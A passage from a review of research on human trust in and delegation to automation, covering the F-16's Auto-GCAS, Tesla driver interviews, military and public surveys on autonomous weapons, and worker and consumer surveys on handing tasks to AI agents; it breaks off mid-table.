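Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot react to it. Fighter pilots sometimes lose their sense of which way is up, and the forces in a hard turn can make them pass out. Older systems only give a warning, which is no use to an unconscious pilot. A disoriented pilot may misunderstand the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* traces work on an automatic alternative back to 1984. A Defense Department study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed, although the armed forces had added many warning systems. The Air Force planned to put Auto-GCAS into service on the F-16 in the summer of 2014.

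The system works in five steps:

1. It uses inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground that the aircraft could hit.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

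The designers' first principle was that the system must not harm the pilot or the aircraft, their second that it must not get in the way of the mission, and their third that it must avoid collisions. Preventing crashes came last even though it was the purpose of the project. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. If the system could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but annoyed a third of pilots so much that they turned it off, it would prevent only about 65 per cent. A less intrusive version that prevented 90 per cent and stayed on in every aircraft would save more lives.

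Engineers had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up by hand at the limit of their comfort, to find out what the pilots would regard as interference. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier projects had defined a needless activation by distance from the ground, but these engineers used time. An aircraft 300 metres from a ridge has three seconds left if it is approaching at 100 metres per second, but only one second at 300 metres per second.

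On the flights, pilots considered an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. The system needs a safety margin to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. If that margin exceeds 1.5 seconds, the system must either annoy the pilot or risk a crash.

### Why pilots resisted it and what changed their minds

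*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) report on interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. All the pilots had flown with Auto-GCAS, and their median time working with it was 2.5 years. They answered an online questionnaire and then talked for 20 to 60 minutes about what had made them trust or distrust the system. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

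Much of the resistance came from pilots' ideas about what makes a good pilot. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. Several interviewed pilots said that it would help their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues saw a risk that pilots who felt no need for the system would turn it off. Interviewees also said that older pilots, who had learned to fly by feel, accepted automation less readily than the "Nintendo" generation.

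Other obstacles had little to do with flying. Combat equipment often got money before safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto-GCAS as improving both combat ability and safety. The crash of an aircraft that did not carry the system prompted rumors that it did not work. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used another system. The test pilots said they would be more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

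Lyons and colleagues concluded that the lack of false alarms did most to persuade the test pilots to accept the system. In interviews, pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have. They recognised its manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, from their training. They had seen the system work in tests, and its designers expected it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in the historical record. They could also see an activation coming, because two arrowheads (chevrons) on the head-up display move towards each other and meet when the system takes over.

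Eleven of the pilots graphed their trust in the system against what they thought it could do, once for when they first encountered it and once for the time of the study. Their trust tended to start below the level they thought the system deserved and end only slightly below it. Because both measures came from the pilots, this close match doesn't establish that their trust was well calibrated. Their opinion of what the system could do could have been wrong.

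The researchers also asked the pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. According to Niedober and colleagues, 65 per cent of the pilots and 80 per cent of 15 engineers who worked on the system chose level 7, at which the machine acts and then informs the human. The pilots' answer is striking because their training teaches them to rely on themselves. But it concerns one manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds, when the pilot may be unconscious and unable to approve anything, so it does not show that the same pilots would accept level 7 for releasing a weapon.

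These interviews took place before the system entered service, so the test pilots' trust cannot have come from rescues in operational flying. Since then, Auto-GCAS has saved F-16s whose pilots had passed out or become disoriented, and a colleague's survival probably persuades pilots more than statistics do. But in a later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent (roughly 17) had experienced an activation themselves. Most of the others must have formed their opinion from training, the system's reputation and colleagues' accounts. The survey linked trust to pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation they were in.

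Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS created a new risk that they would rely on it to fly closer to the ground. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. The chevrons help a pilot anticipate what the system will do, but a pilot could also use them to gauge how close to the ground it is possible to go. For this reason the test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who test systems during development typically wanted them off, while those who test systems for operational use typically wanted them on.

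Koltai and colleagues warn that their sample may have been biased in the system's favour because these pilots had helped to develop and test it. Ordinary squadron pilots, who had no say in when the aircraft takes over, might be harder to convince.

### Tesla drivers as supervisors

Auto-GCAS does nothing for almost the whole flight and then acts alone, whereas Tesla's driving software steers and brakes for hours while the driver has to be ready to intervene at any moment. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which also turns at junctions. They excluded another four, which were in German.

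The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Drivers described when they had felt safe or unsafe, how their trust had changed, and whether they kept their hands on the wheel. Nobody asked them about meaningful human control, but Suryana and colleagues later searched the transcripts for evidence on tracking (whether the car responded to people's reasons) and tracing (whether someone understood the car and accepted responsibility for it).

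For tracking, the researchers compared drivers' descriptions of four safety features with Tesla's own, and noted whether the driver trusted each feature and felt safe. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did well on both counts in more than 80 per cent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. One driver had to steer around a piece of wood that the car had not reacted to. Another heard a loud collision warning about every three seconds because the display kept restarting.

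Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described but still disappointed the driver. One driver complained that the car braked hard for someone turning across its path about 200 metres ahead, who would easily have cleared the road in time. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car takes eight seconds to cover that distance. The car had detected a real vehicle, but it reacted so early that the driver worried about being hit from behind. Auto-GCAS engineers had spent their test flights eliminating this kind of nuisance. Another driver felt unsafe because the car, while staying in its lane, passed too close to parked vehicles. No driver who described a feature failing still spoke well of it.

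For tracing, Suryana and colleagues used the duties Tesla gives its drivers: stay alert, keep their hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car, and remain responsible for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, 13 mentioned keeping one hand there, and 16 said it depended on the software they were using. These figures count only the drivers who raised each point, so they don't measure how common it was among all 99. Some drivers rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on its sensor, and one jiggled the wheel whenever a reminder appeared.

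Drivers tended to relax with Autopilot, especially on familiar or empty highways, where some looked at the scenery for longer than they would have dared to otherwise. With FSD Beta they kept their hands ready and watched closely. One driver explained that Autopilot had "never done as much wrong". The drivers therefore supervised FSD Beta better because they trusted it less. If this pattern is general, people will supervise such software less well as it improves, until it is good enough to need no supervision.

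All nineteen drivers who addressed the question of responsibility accepted it, and one added that blaming Autopilot in court would not work. However, accepting responsibility is easier than supervising the car. A driver who looks at the scenery and agrees that any crash would be their own fault meets part of the tracing condition, but is not ready to protect a cyclist the car fails to detect. The test of drivers' knowledge was also rather undemanding. Someone may know the rule about hands on the wheel without knowing that the car can miss debris on the road, and tracing requires knowledge of such limits.

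Some drivers said that the software made them more attentive, because they could check their mirrors or look further ahead instead of keeping the car centred. They may be right, but people are bad at reporting what they failed to notice. Drivers' admissions of inattention are more believable, because they had little reason to invent them. Tesla has changed its software since the interviews, so the complaints about phantom braking may not apply to the cars on sale now.

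### Soldiers, space engineers and users of an unbuilt submarine

Other interviewees had less experience of the machines they were asked about, or none. Pekarev interviewed Estonian military personnel about robotic vehicles for *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (2023), and discussed the results further in a dissertation, *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (2024). The 18 participants were 14 officers, from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two non-commissioned officers and two civilians. Eight had trained on such vehicles or served in units that used them. Each answered 21 open questions in about an hour, including some on autonomous weapons, who would be accountable for them, and whether to ban them.

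Most participants doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian, especially in a town where fighters mix with the population. Some replied that soldiers also make mistakes when they are tired or under stress, and that a machine might spot things they would miss. The participants thought a robot might hold a position better than soldiers could, but that no simple rule could tell it how to use minimal force. They wanted people to make the final decision, and said the commander who ordered the weapon's use was responsible, rather than its programmer or manufacturer. Those who had worked with the vehicles were more optimistic, and senior officers were especially sceptical.

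The participants did not expect robots to save labour. They thought a headquarters would need more technicians and legal advisers, which would slow it down and make it easier for the enemy to find. They also worried that a robot might report a target where soldiers at the same spot saw none, leaving the commander to decide which to believe. Many would rather have spent the money on conventional equipment. They described war as a struggle between human wills, and Pekarev reports that they thought nobody could program patriotism into a machine.

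Pekarev also held focus groups with 53 ordinary citizens, who had much the same opinions as the military participants on decisions, responsibility and development. The military participants may therefore have drawn less on professional knowledge than their ranks suggest. They spoke between July and September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and might answer differently after watching that war.

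Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals, each from a different company, in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Most were engineers who had become managers or executives, and one had operated spacecraft. The researchers asked what determines how autonomous a new system will be, what advantages and disadvantages autonomy has, and whether people will still be needed to control such systems.

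Some missions had to be automated because they were so far away. One interviewee described a mission with a signal delay of an hour or more and operations that take only a few minutes, so nobody on Earth could intervene in time. Without automation, large fleets would need thousands of coordinated people. But computers that can survive in space are still weak, so complicated decisions are left to humans. One company planned to control its first missions largely by hand and use the data to automate later ones.

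These interviewees often trusted the machine more than the operator. One did not want people "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. But they still gave people roles that the mission did not require. One company let humans abort an operation to build trust, even though aborting at the wrong moment could increase the danger. On another project, designers gave astronauts tasks so they would feel involved during a long mission. Interviewees also considered cost, but disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One compared it to spending $100 to save a nickel. Another expected large savings in the long run, partly because a company would no longer have to train staff for rare events.

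The remaining study, *Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025), concerns a vehicle that its interviewees could only imagine. The Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM) is a German project to build a modular, uncrewed, fuel-cell-powered underwater vehicle that works largely by itself for long periods. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Schmitz and Braun interviewed 21 potential operators from fields such as marine research, offshore energy and ship safety, who might program the vehicle's missions, monitor it from the shore or dive alongside it. The questions covered its usefulness, safety and ethics, and what the interviewees' trust in it would depend on.

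Participants said the vehicle could explore beneath Arctic ice, where neither people nor remotely operated vehicles can go. It could also take over dull and dangerous work, and let offshore workers do their jobs from land, near their families. Participants wanted it to show its plans and explain its decisions. They also wanted it to carry spare propulsion and navigation systems, because nobody would be on board to repair it. One participant said that a mistake a week would destroy trust, and another said that in a canal, a two-second delay could cause a collision. Several wanted a manufacturer with a good reputation and a service team they could reach at any hour.

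Many operators recognised that they were torn between wanting the benefits of machine autonomy and wanting to keep control, particularly in ethically or operationally uncertain situations. Schmitz and Braun found that operators were more willing to delegate if they kept a sense of personal agency, even when they would not actually be able to intervene.

### The reasons compared

The table sorts the interviewees' reasons into nine kinds. An empty cell means that the reason did not figure prominently on that side.

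| Reason | For handing a function over | For keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The pilot may be unconscious; offshore workers could stay on land | Mistakes could kill civilians or destroy a spacecraft |
| Speed | A pull-up has to begin within 1.5 seconds; a space operation is over before a signal arrives | |
| Workload | Drivers no longer make constant small corrections; fleets would need thousands of people | Robots would need extra technicians and legal advisers |
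| Reach | Arctic ice and deep space are beyond direct human control | Nobody is there to repair a fault |
| Reliability | Pilots saw the system work; lane keeping did well on long trips | Phantom braking; doubts about telling fighters from civilians |
| Predictability | The F-16 pulls up as a pilot would, and the chevrons announce it | An operator may not understand how the machine reached a decision |
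| Ability to take back control | Auto-GCAS returns control and has an off switch | People want to be able to stop a spacecraft's operation |
| Accountability | | The driver or commander will have to answer for the result |
| Professional identity | Auto-GCAS could count as a combat aid | Good pilots supposedly don't crash; soldiers fight with their own will |

Cost does not fit any of these, although it mattered a great deal to the space professionals, who choose designs and budgets. An F-16 pilot deciding whether to use a system in flight has no reason to think about what it cost to develop.

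Operators disagree least about speed and reach, because these reasons apply where human control isn't possible. When a signal takes an hour to arrive, nobody has to compare human judgement with the machine's. Operators disagree more about workload, and their answers depend on whose work they have in mind. A Tesla driver who finds steering less tiring and an officer who thinks of the people needed to keep a unit of robots running can both be right.

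The pilots and drivers interviewed judged a machine's reliability by its timing as well as its accuracy, and they didn't want it to intervene when they had the situation under control. This helps explain why drivers can lose trust in a feature that works as its manufacturer describes. It also suggests that designers can make a system more acceptable by having it wait longer before intervening, but only if its sensors and maps are good enough to make waiting safe.

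The desire to take back control is the hardest reason to interpret, because having control is different from feeling in control. The off switch on Auto-GCAS gives the pilot a real choice before the manoeuvre begins. People can also use the abort command on the spacecraft, though they may be better off not using it. The potential operators of the MUM seemed partly content to feel a sense of agency without having any power. A designer who provides only that feeling may get operators to delegate, but has not given them meaningful human control.

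Operators who mentioned accountability almost always gave it as a reason to keep a function. Nobody is reported as saying that they would hand over a decision to avoid blame, but this is weak evidence that the motive is absent, because few people would admit it to an interviewer. The military participants and the Tesla drivers agreed that the human in charge should answer for the outcome, although several of the drivers neglected the duties they described.

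Professional identity depends on which function people regard as the core of their job. Test pilots accepted an automatic pull-up once it no longer interfered with flying or fighting. The Estonian officers saw leadership and the will to fight as the core of their profession, so a supply robot would presumably have threatened their professional identity less than one that gave orders. This reason can also look like a judgement about reliability. A pilot who says the system is useful for others but unnecessary for themselves is making a claim about their own skill, which could be checked against the crash record.

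The moral arguments that philosophers find most important play a small part in these answers. The military participants wanted people to make decisions about life and death, but Pekarev found that ethics was not a central concern for them and that practical matters took precedence. Pekarev adds that the questions may not have prompted deeper reflection. The interviews therefore don't establish that operators reject the argument from dignity, as they may never have been asked about it in terms they recognised.

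### How far to trust the answers

These studies are too small or too selective to show how common any reason is. Five space professionals cannot represent an industry, and Schmitz and Braun say that their 21 interviews do not generalise. The Tesla sample is larger, but the researchers recruited it through groups for Tesla enthusiasts and then through those people's acquaintances, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. Less careful drivers and those who had given up on the software are therefore probably missing. All 15 test pilots were born in the United States, so the suggestion by a few of them that pilots from more conformist cultures would rely more on Auto-GCAS is a guess about people the researchers did not interview.

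Operators' answers about imaginary machines may also change once they use real ones. A marine biologist who says that the MUM must explain each decision might start to ignore the explanations after receiving forty in a day. An operator may insist on a veto and never use it, or distrust the vehicle at first and depend on it within a month. The test pilots' own graphs show how much opinions can change with experience.

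Even experienced and honest people may not know why they acted as they did. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. They talked about the quality of the stockings instead. Similarly, pilots who say they trust Auto-GCAS because its manoeuvre is familiar may really trust it because they liked the engineers. The test pilots did think highly of the engineers, and some said this had raised their trust before they flew with the system.

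Interviews are more useful for finding possible causes than for choosing between them. Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether the chevron display made pilots bolder. Some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without them, and the researchers would compare how far each group's altitude changed from its usual level, so the result would not depend on the pilots' own accounts.

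## Surveys of which tasks people would hand over

Surveys can show how common operators' reasons are and how important each is relative to the others. However, most respondents have never used the machine they are asked about, unlike the fighter pilots surveyed about Auto-GCAS.

### Air support from a cockpit or from a distance

In 2014 and early 2015, the American political scientists Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers from all the US services to learn when they prefer a crewed aircraft to a drone, and why (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). The controllers direct aircraft that support ground troops and clear them to release weapons, while the observers help with information about targets.

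The researchers had published their main results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017. Respondents leaned towards crewed aircraft when lives were at risk. In scenarios that were dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft, and almost 90 per cent did when the enemy was close and a strike could easily hit friendly troops. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted A-10s. The aircraft is the same in both cases, so its speed and weapons can't explain the choice. Some respondents seemed to want a pilot who shared the danger.

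However, the drones in the survey were Predators and Reapers, which people fly by remote control. A human pilot would talk to the controllers over the radio and fire the weapon whichever aircraft they chose. Their answers therefore show where they wanted the pilot to be, but are weak evidence of whether they would delegate a strike to a machine.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "trust" is closer to what Lee and See call an intention to rely on a machine than to what Lee and See call trust. The distinction matters because critics of the survey responded by citing records of use.

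Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, attributed the results mainly to inexperience. Howard had been a controller, and the two argued that few controllers outside special operations had worked much with armed drones. As for the ten A-10s, they suspected that a cavalryman in 1913 would have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. They knew of only one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had hit American troops, against dozens for crewed aircraft, although there were more crewed aircraft. They also saw an advantage in the pilot not sharing the danger, since a pilot who can't be shot down can ignore the risk and stay to help.

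Two months later, nine officers, most of whom had flown drones, raised more objections in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that fires observers are not qualified to control air strikes, so their preferences are weak evidence of what controllers would do. They also criticised the snowball sample, in which respondents suggest further respondents, because people tend to suggest acquaintances who think as they do.

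Anderson and colleagues' main evidence came from the campaign against the Islamic State. In the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. These strikes show that controllers there trusted the drone, if trust means willingness to use it, but not that they preferred it to crewed aircraft. Anderson and colleagues explain that the bombs on crewed aircraft were often too large for such strikes, while the Reaper carried a small missile, so a controller who would have preferred a crewed aircraft with the same missile would still have called the Reaper.

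Other figures suggest that the answer depends on the function. Predators and Reapers carried out about 7 per cent of the strikes in the region in 2015, but they helped with roughly 81 per cent of the Air Force's strikes, often by finding the target and passing it to another aircraft. Controllers may prefer to search with drones and strike with crewed aircraft, or they may use crewed aircraft only because they need heavier bombs.

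Macdonald and Schneider had replied to Askonas and Howard before the drone crews wrote. They said they had studied what controllers believed, not whether those beliefs were correct, and had checked whether experience made a difference. On average, drones made up 20 per cent of the aircraft that respondents had controlled. Respondents with a higher share were slightly keener on drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). Among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots, the preference for drones doubled. This was not statistically significant either, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 11 times in 100 if contact made no difference (p = 0.11). These calculations also assume a random sample, but the survey used a snowball sample. The survey therefore does not settle whether familiarity would have changed controllers' minds.

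### Future officers and armed robots

A survey of Australian officer cadets addressed delegation more directly, because the machines in it made some decisions themselves. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) analysed early-2019 survey answers from more than 800 cadets and midshipmen. The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, in four scenarios with increasingly independent robots.

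Few respondents objected to a robot when a human controlled all its functions (3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling) or when it could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself under human control (6 per cent). But when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area, only 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing, and many more were unsure than before. When it could decide on force independently, 42 per cent of navy cadets, 48 per cent of army cadets and 50 per cent of air force cadets were unwilling to some degree.

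Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority of cadets would refuse to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, but their figures come to about 47 per cent when weighted by the size of each service. They may have counted the unsure as unwilling, as they did when they described almost 52 per cent of army cadets as uncomfortable with the third scenario. A more careful reading is that the cadets became divided when the robot began to make decisions about force. Letting it perform other functions had reduced support very little.

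The cadets also rated how important various benefits and risks were to their views.

| Benefit or risk | Share of cadets who called it important |
|---|---|
| Less harm to their own forces, allies or civilians | 83–89% |
| Accurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Problems of accountability | 59.4% |
| Lower costs | 26.5% |
| Less harm to enemy fighters | under 12% |

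Accountability, which is central to Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons, mattered to most cadets, but clearly less than control and accuracy. Cost savings, which defence planners often cite, mattered little to them.

In the four scenarios, however, a cadet who reads about a more independent robot may also imagine that it is less accurate or more likely to kill civilians. The drop in willingness may therefore come partly from these assumptions, and nobody can tell from the answers how large that part is.

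### How a conjoint experiment isolates one attribute

A conjoint experiment deals with this problem by stating the other attributes and varying them at random. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used one in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. It worked as follows:

1. Lushenko chose nine attributes of a military AI system, such as its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and gave each several possible levels.
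2. A computer put together a description by picking a level for each attribute at random. One officer might read about a fully autonomous system for strikes with maximum precision, few civilian deaths and no regulation.
3. The officer rated their trust in that system from 1 to 5, then did the same for other random descriptions, nine in all.
4. Lushenko averaged the ratings of all systems that shared a level, such as full autonomy, and compared them with the average for another level.

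Since the computer chose every level independently, the fully autonomous systems were on average just as precise, as deadly to civilians and as well regulated as the others, so any difference in trust beyond chance must come from the autonomy itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. The difference, −0.09, is the average marginal component effect. Because it is an average, the effect could be larger for some combinations of attributes than for others.

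| Change in the description | Effect on trust (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of striking | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

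One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a step, while the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by more than a whole step. The size of an effect depends on the range the researcher chose, and a narrower range of deaths would probably have produced a smaller effect. The results therefore don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about autonomy.

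Officers trusted systems with shared control more than either fully autonomous systems or those a human operated manually. Full autonomy reduced trust most when combined with strikes, which lowered it by a further 0.12. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another would accept a strike system without an accountable human only if its precision exceeded 95 per cent.

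Neither where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries used it made a clear difference. The second result is surprising, given how often supporters of autonomous weapons cite competition with China and Russia.

The sample was small. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier article on the same survey, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings, and warns that the officers do not represent the armed forces as a whole. Still, the officers seem to have considered their ratings, because their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time when they saw the same description twice.

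There is more doubt about what the officers were rating. They read about army forces adopting a new technology in a large war, and the 2024 article describes their answers as trust on the battlefield. The 2026 article presents the same answers as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko argues that such attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests anyone who disagrees should run the experiment with strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to apply the results to weapons and reconnaissance than to advice for a president.

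Age or rank may also matter. Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets a month later. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a great deal to the mission.

### The public in nine countries

The public is fairly permissive about military AI, though officers might be expected to accept it more readily. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and the uses in each group were increasingly automated.

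| Use of AI | US | UK | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-lethal* | | | |
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.36 |
| *Lethal* | | | |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting options for attack during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.28 |
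| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 5.06 |

Respondents in all nine countries rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but only the British rated it below 4, the middle of the scale. Americans rated a non-lethal system 0.16 lower when it acted by itself than when it made recommendations, and a lethal one 0.52 lower. Like the Australian cadets and the war-college officers, they minded autonomy most when it involved killing.

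This design separates lethality from automation less cleanly than a conjoint experiment would, because each combination has only one example and the examples differ in other ways. Evacuation routes save lives and jamming drones don't, so some of the difference between those two ratings may have nothing to do with automation. The six uses also omit the levels of automation at which an operator approves or vetoes an action. Jungherr and colleagues class the suggestions for attack as "human-in-the-loop", but the AI in that example only gives advice, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The survey therefore can't show whether people would accept a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

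A good opinion of AI in general was the strongest predictor of support. On the seven-point scales, people who rated the benefits of AI one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average, with other attitudes held constant. Each extra point of hawkishness about military force was linked to a rise of 0.17 points. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions had almost no link with support for the six uses combined (−0.01). It was linked to lower support for the fully autonomous weapon (standardised coefficient −0.17), but a good opinion of AI was much more strongly linked to support for that weapon (0.74).

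Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may consider AI powerful and want their own country to have it. A simpler explanation is that some respondents give high ratings to almost anything. The researchers removed people who chose the same number for every item in a list under suspicious conditions, but these checks would miss people with a milder tendency to rate everything highly.

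### Work tasks and the Human Agency Scale

Few civilian tasks involve killing, so other considerations have more room. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, cite a framework that Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed in 2019, in which four factors jointly determine which tasks people will hand over to AI. A wedding speech and a tax return show how they can differ:

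- Motivation is how much a person wants to do the task themselves. A bride's father may want to write the speech, while hardly anyone does their taxes for pleasure.
- Difficulty covers the effort and skill the task demands. A complicated tax return is a good reason to look for help.
- Risk is what could go wrong and how much it would matter. A mistake could mean an embarrassing toast or a fine.
- Trust is the person's belief that the machine is able to do the task and will do it the way they want.

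The factors can conflict. A difficult tax return makes delegation more attractive, but it often has more money at stake, which makes a mistake worse. In Lubars and Tan's survey of 100 tasks, trust was the factor most closely linked to people's preferences, and people showed little desire to give AI full control.

Yijia Shao and colleagues applied a similar approach to paid work in 2025. They asked about 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. To describe how much of a task should stay with the worker, they devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

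- H1: The AI agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: The agent needs a little human input at a few important points.
- H3: Human and agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: The agent needs substantial human input to complete the task.
- H5: The task depends on continuous human involvement.

A higher number means more human involvement, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An accountant might choose H1 for copying figures from invoices, H3 for preparing a forecast, and H5 for telling a client that the business is failing.

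Workers most often wanted the equal partnership of H3. Shao and colleagues also had AI experts rate how much human involvement each task needed. Wheeler and colleagues report that for nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought technically necessary. The experts estimated what agents could do without people, whereas the workers said what they wanted, so the gap doesn't show that the workers misjudged the technology. Someone can want to keep a task because it is the best part of the job. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the gap is probably wider now, unless workers have also come to want less involvement.

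### Everyday tasks

Most chatbot use is now unrelated to work, so Wheeler and colleagues extended the question to the rest of life. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant answered questions about one random scenario from each area. This produced 2,601 evaluations and let the researchers compare the same person's answers across areas such as travel and health.

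The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Work averaged 1.96, physical health 1.95 and creative work 1.93. Across all scenarios, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent.

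Average scores can hide disagreement. Personal finance had a middling score of 2.07, but its respondents were among the most likely to refuse all automation (18.7 per cent) and also among the most likely to want the AI to do everything (17 per cent). A banking agent set to the average level of automation would not suit either group.

The researchers then estimated how each attitude related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other attitudes constant. They measured most attitudes on five-point scales.

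| One point more of this attitude | Change in automation wanted (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| Wish for the AI to lead when working with a human | +0.20 |
| Expected savings of money | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy | no clear link |
| Effect of the task on other people's well-being | no clear link |

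Moving from the lowest to the highest level of trust corresponds to an increase of almost two points in automation, about twice the gap between travel and mental health. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of worry about fulfilment corresponds to a drop of only 0.3. This effect is small, but it is the clearest sign in the survey that people keep some tasks because doing them is worthwhile. Better AI would not remove that kind of reason, because someone who likes painting would still want to paint, however well an agent could do it.

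On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.02 for an AI alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of a human and an AI. People thus trusted the team quite a lot more than the AI alone, but barely more than the human alone.

### Bounded autonomy

Everyone who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues coded 2,156 of these answers. In two-thirds of them, people asked for help or collaboration, in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result, and in about a quarter they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy, in which the machine does much of the work while a human keeps oversight or the final decision.

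The evidence for the final decision is weaker than for the rest. People explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8 per cent of the answers. The true share is probably higher, since the question didn't mention approval and many people may assume that an agent will ask before it spends their money. But the answers don't confirm this, and people who wanted no automation at all never saw the question.

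In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 people, most of them in Germany, about how much autonomy an in-car agent should have over 14 functions, from the seat position to overtaking. Respondents could pick more than one of five autonomy levels for each function.

| Level | Who does what | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver acts without help | 28% |
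| 1 | The driver acts, with suggestions from the system | 22% |
| 2 | The system acts if the driver approves | 26% |
| 3 | The system acts unless the driver vetoes | 12% |
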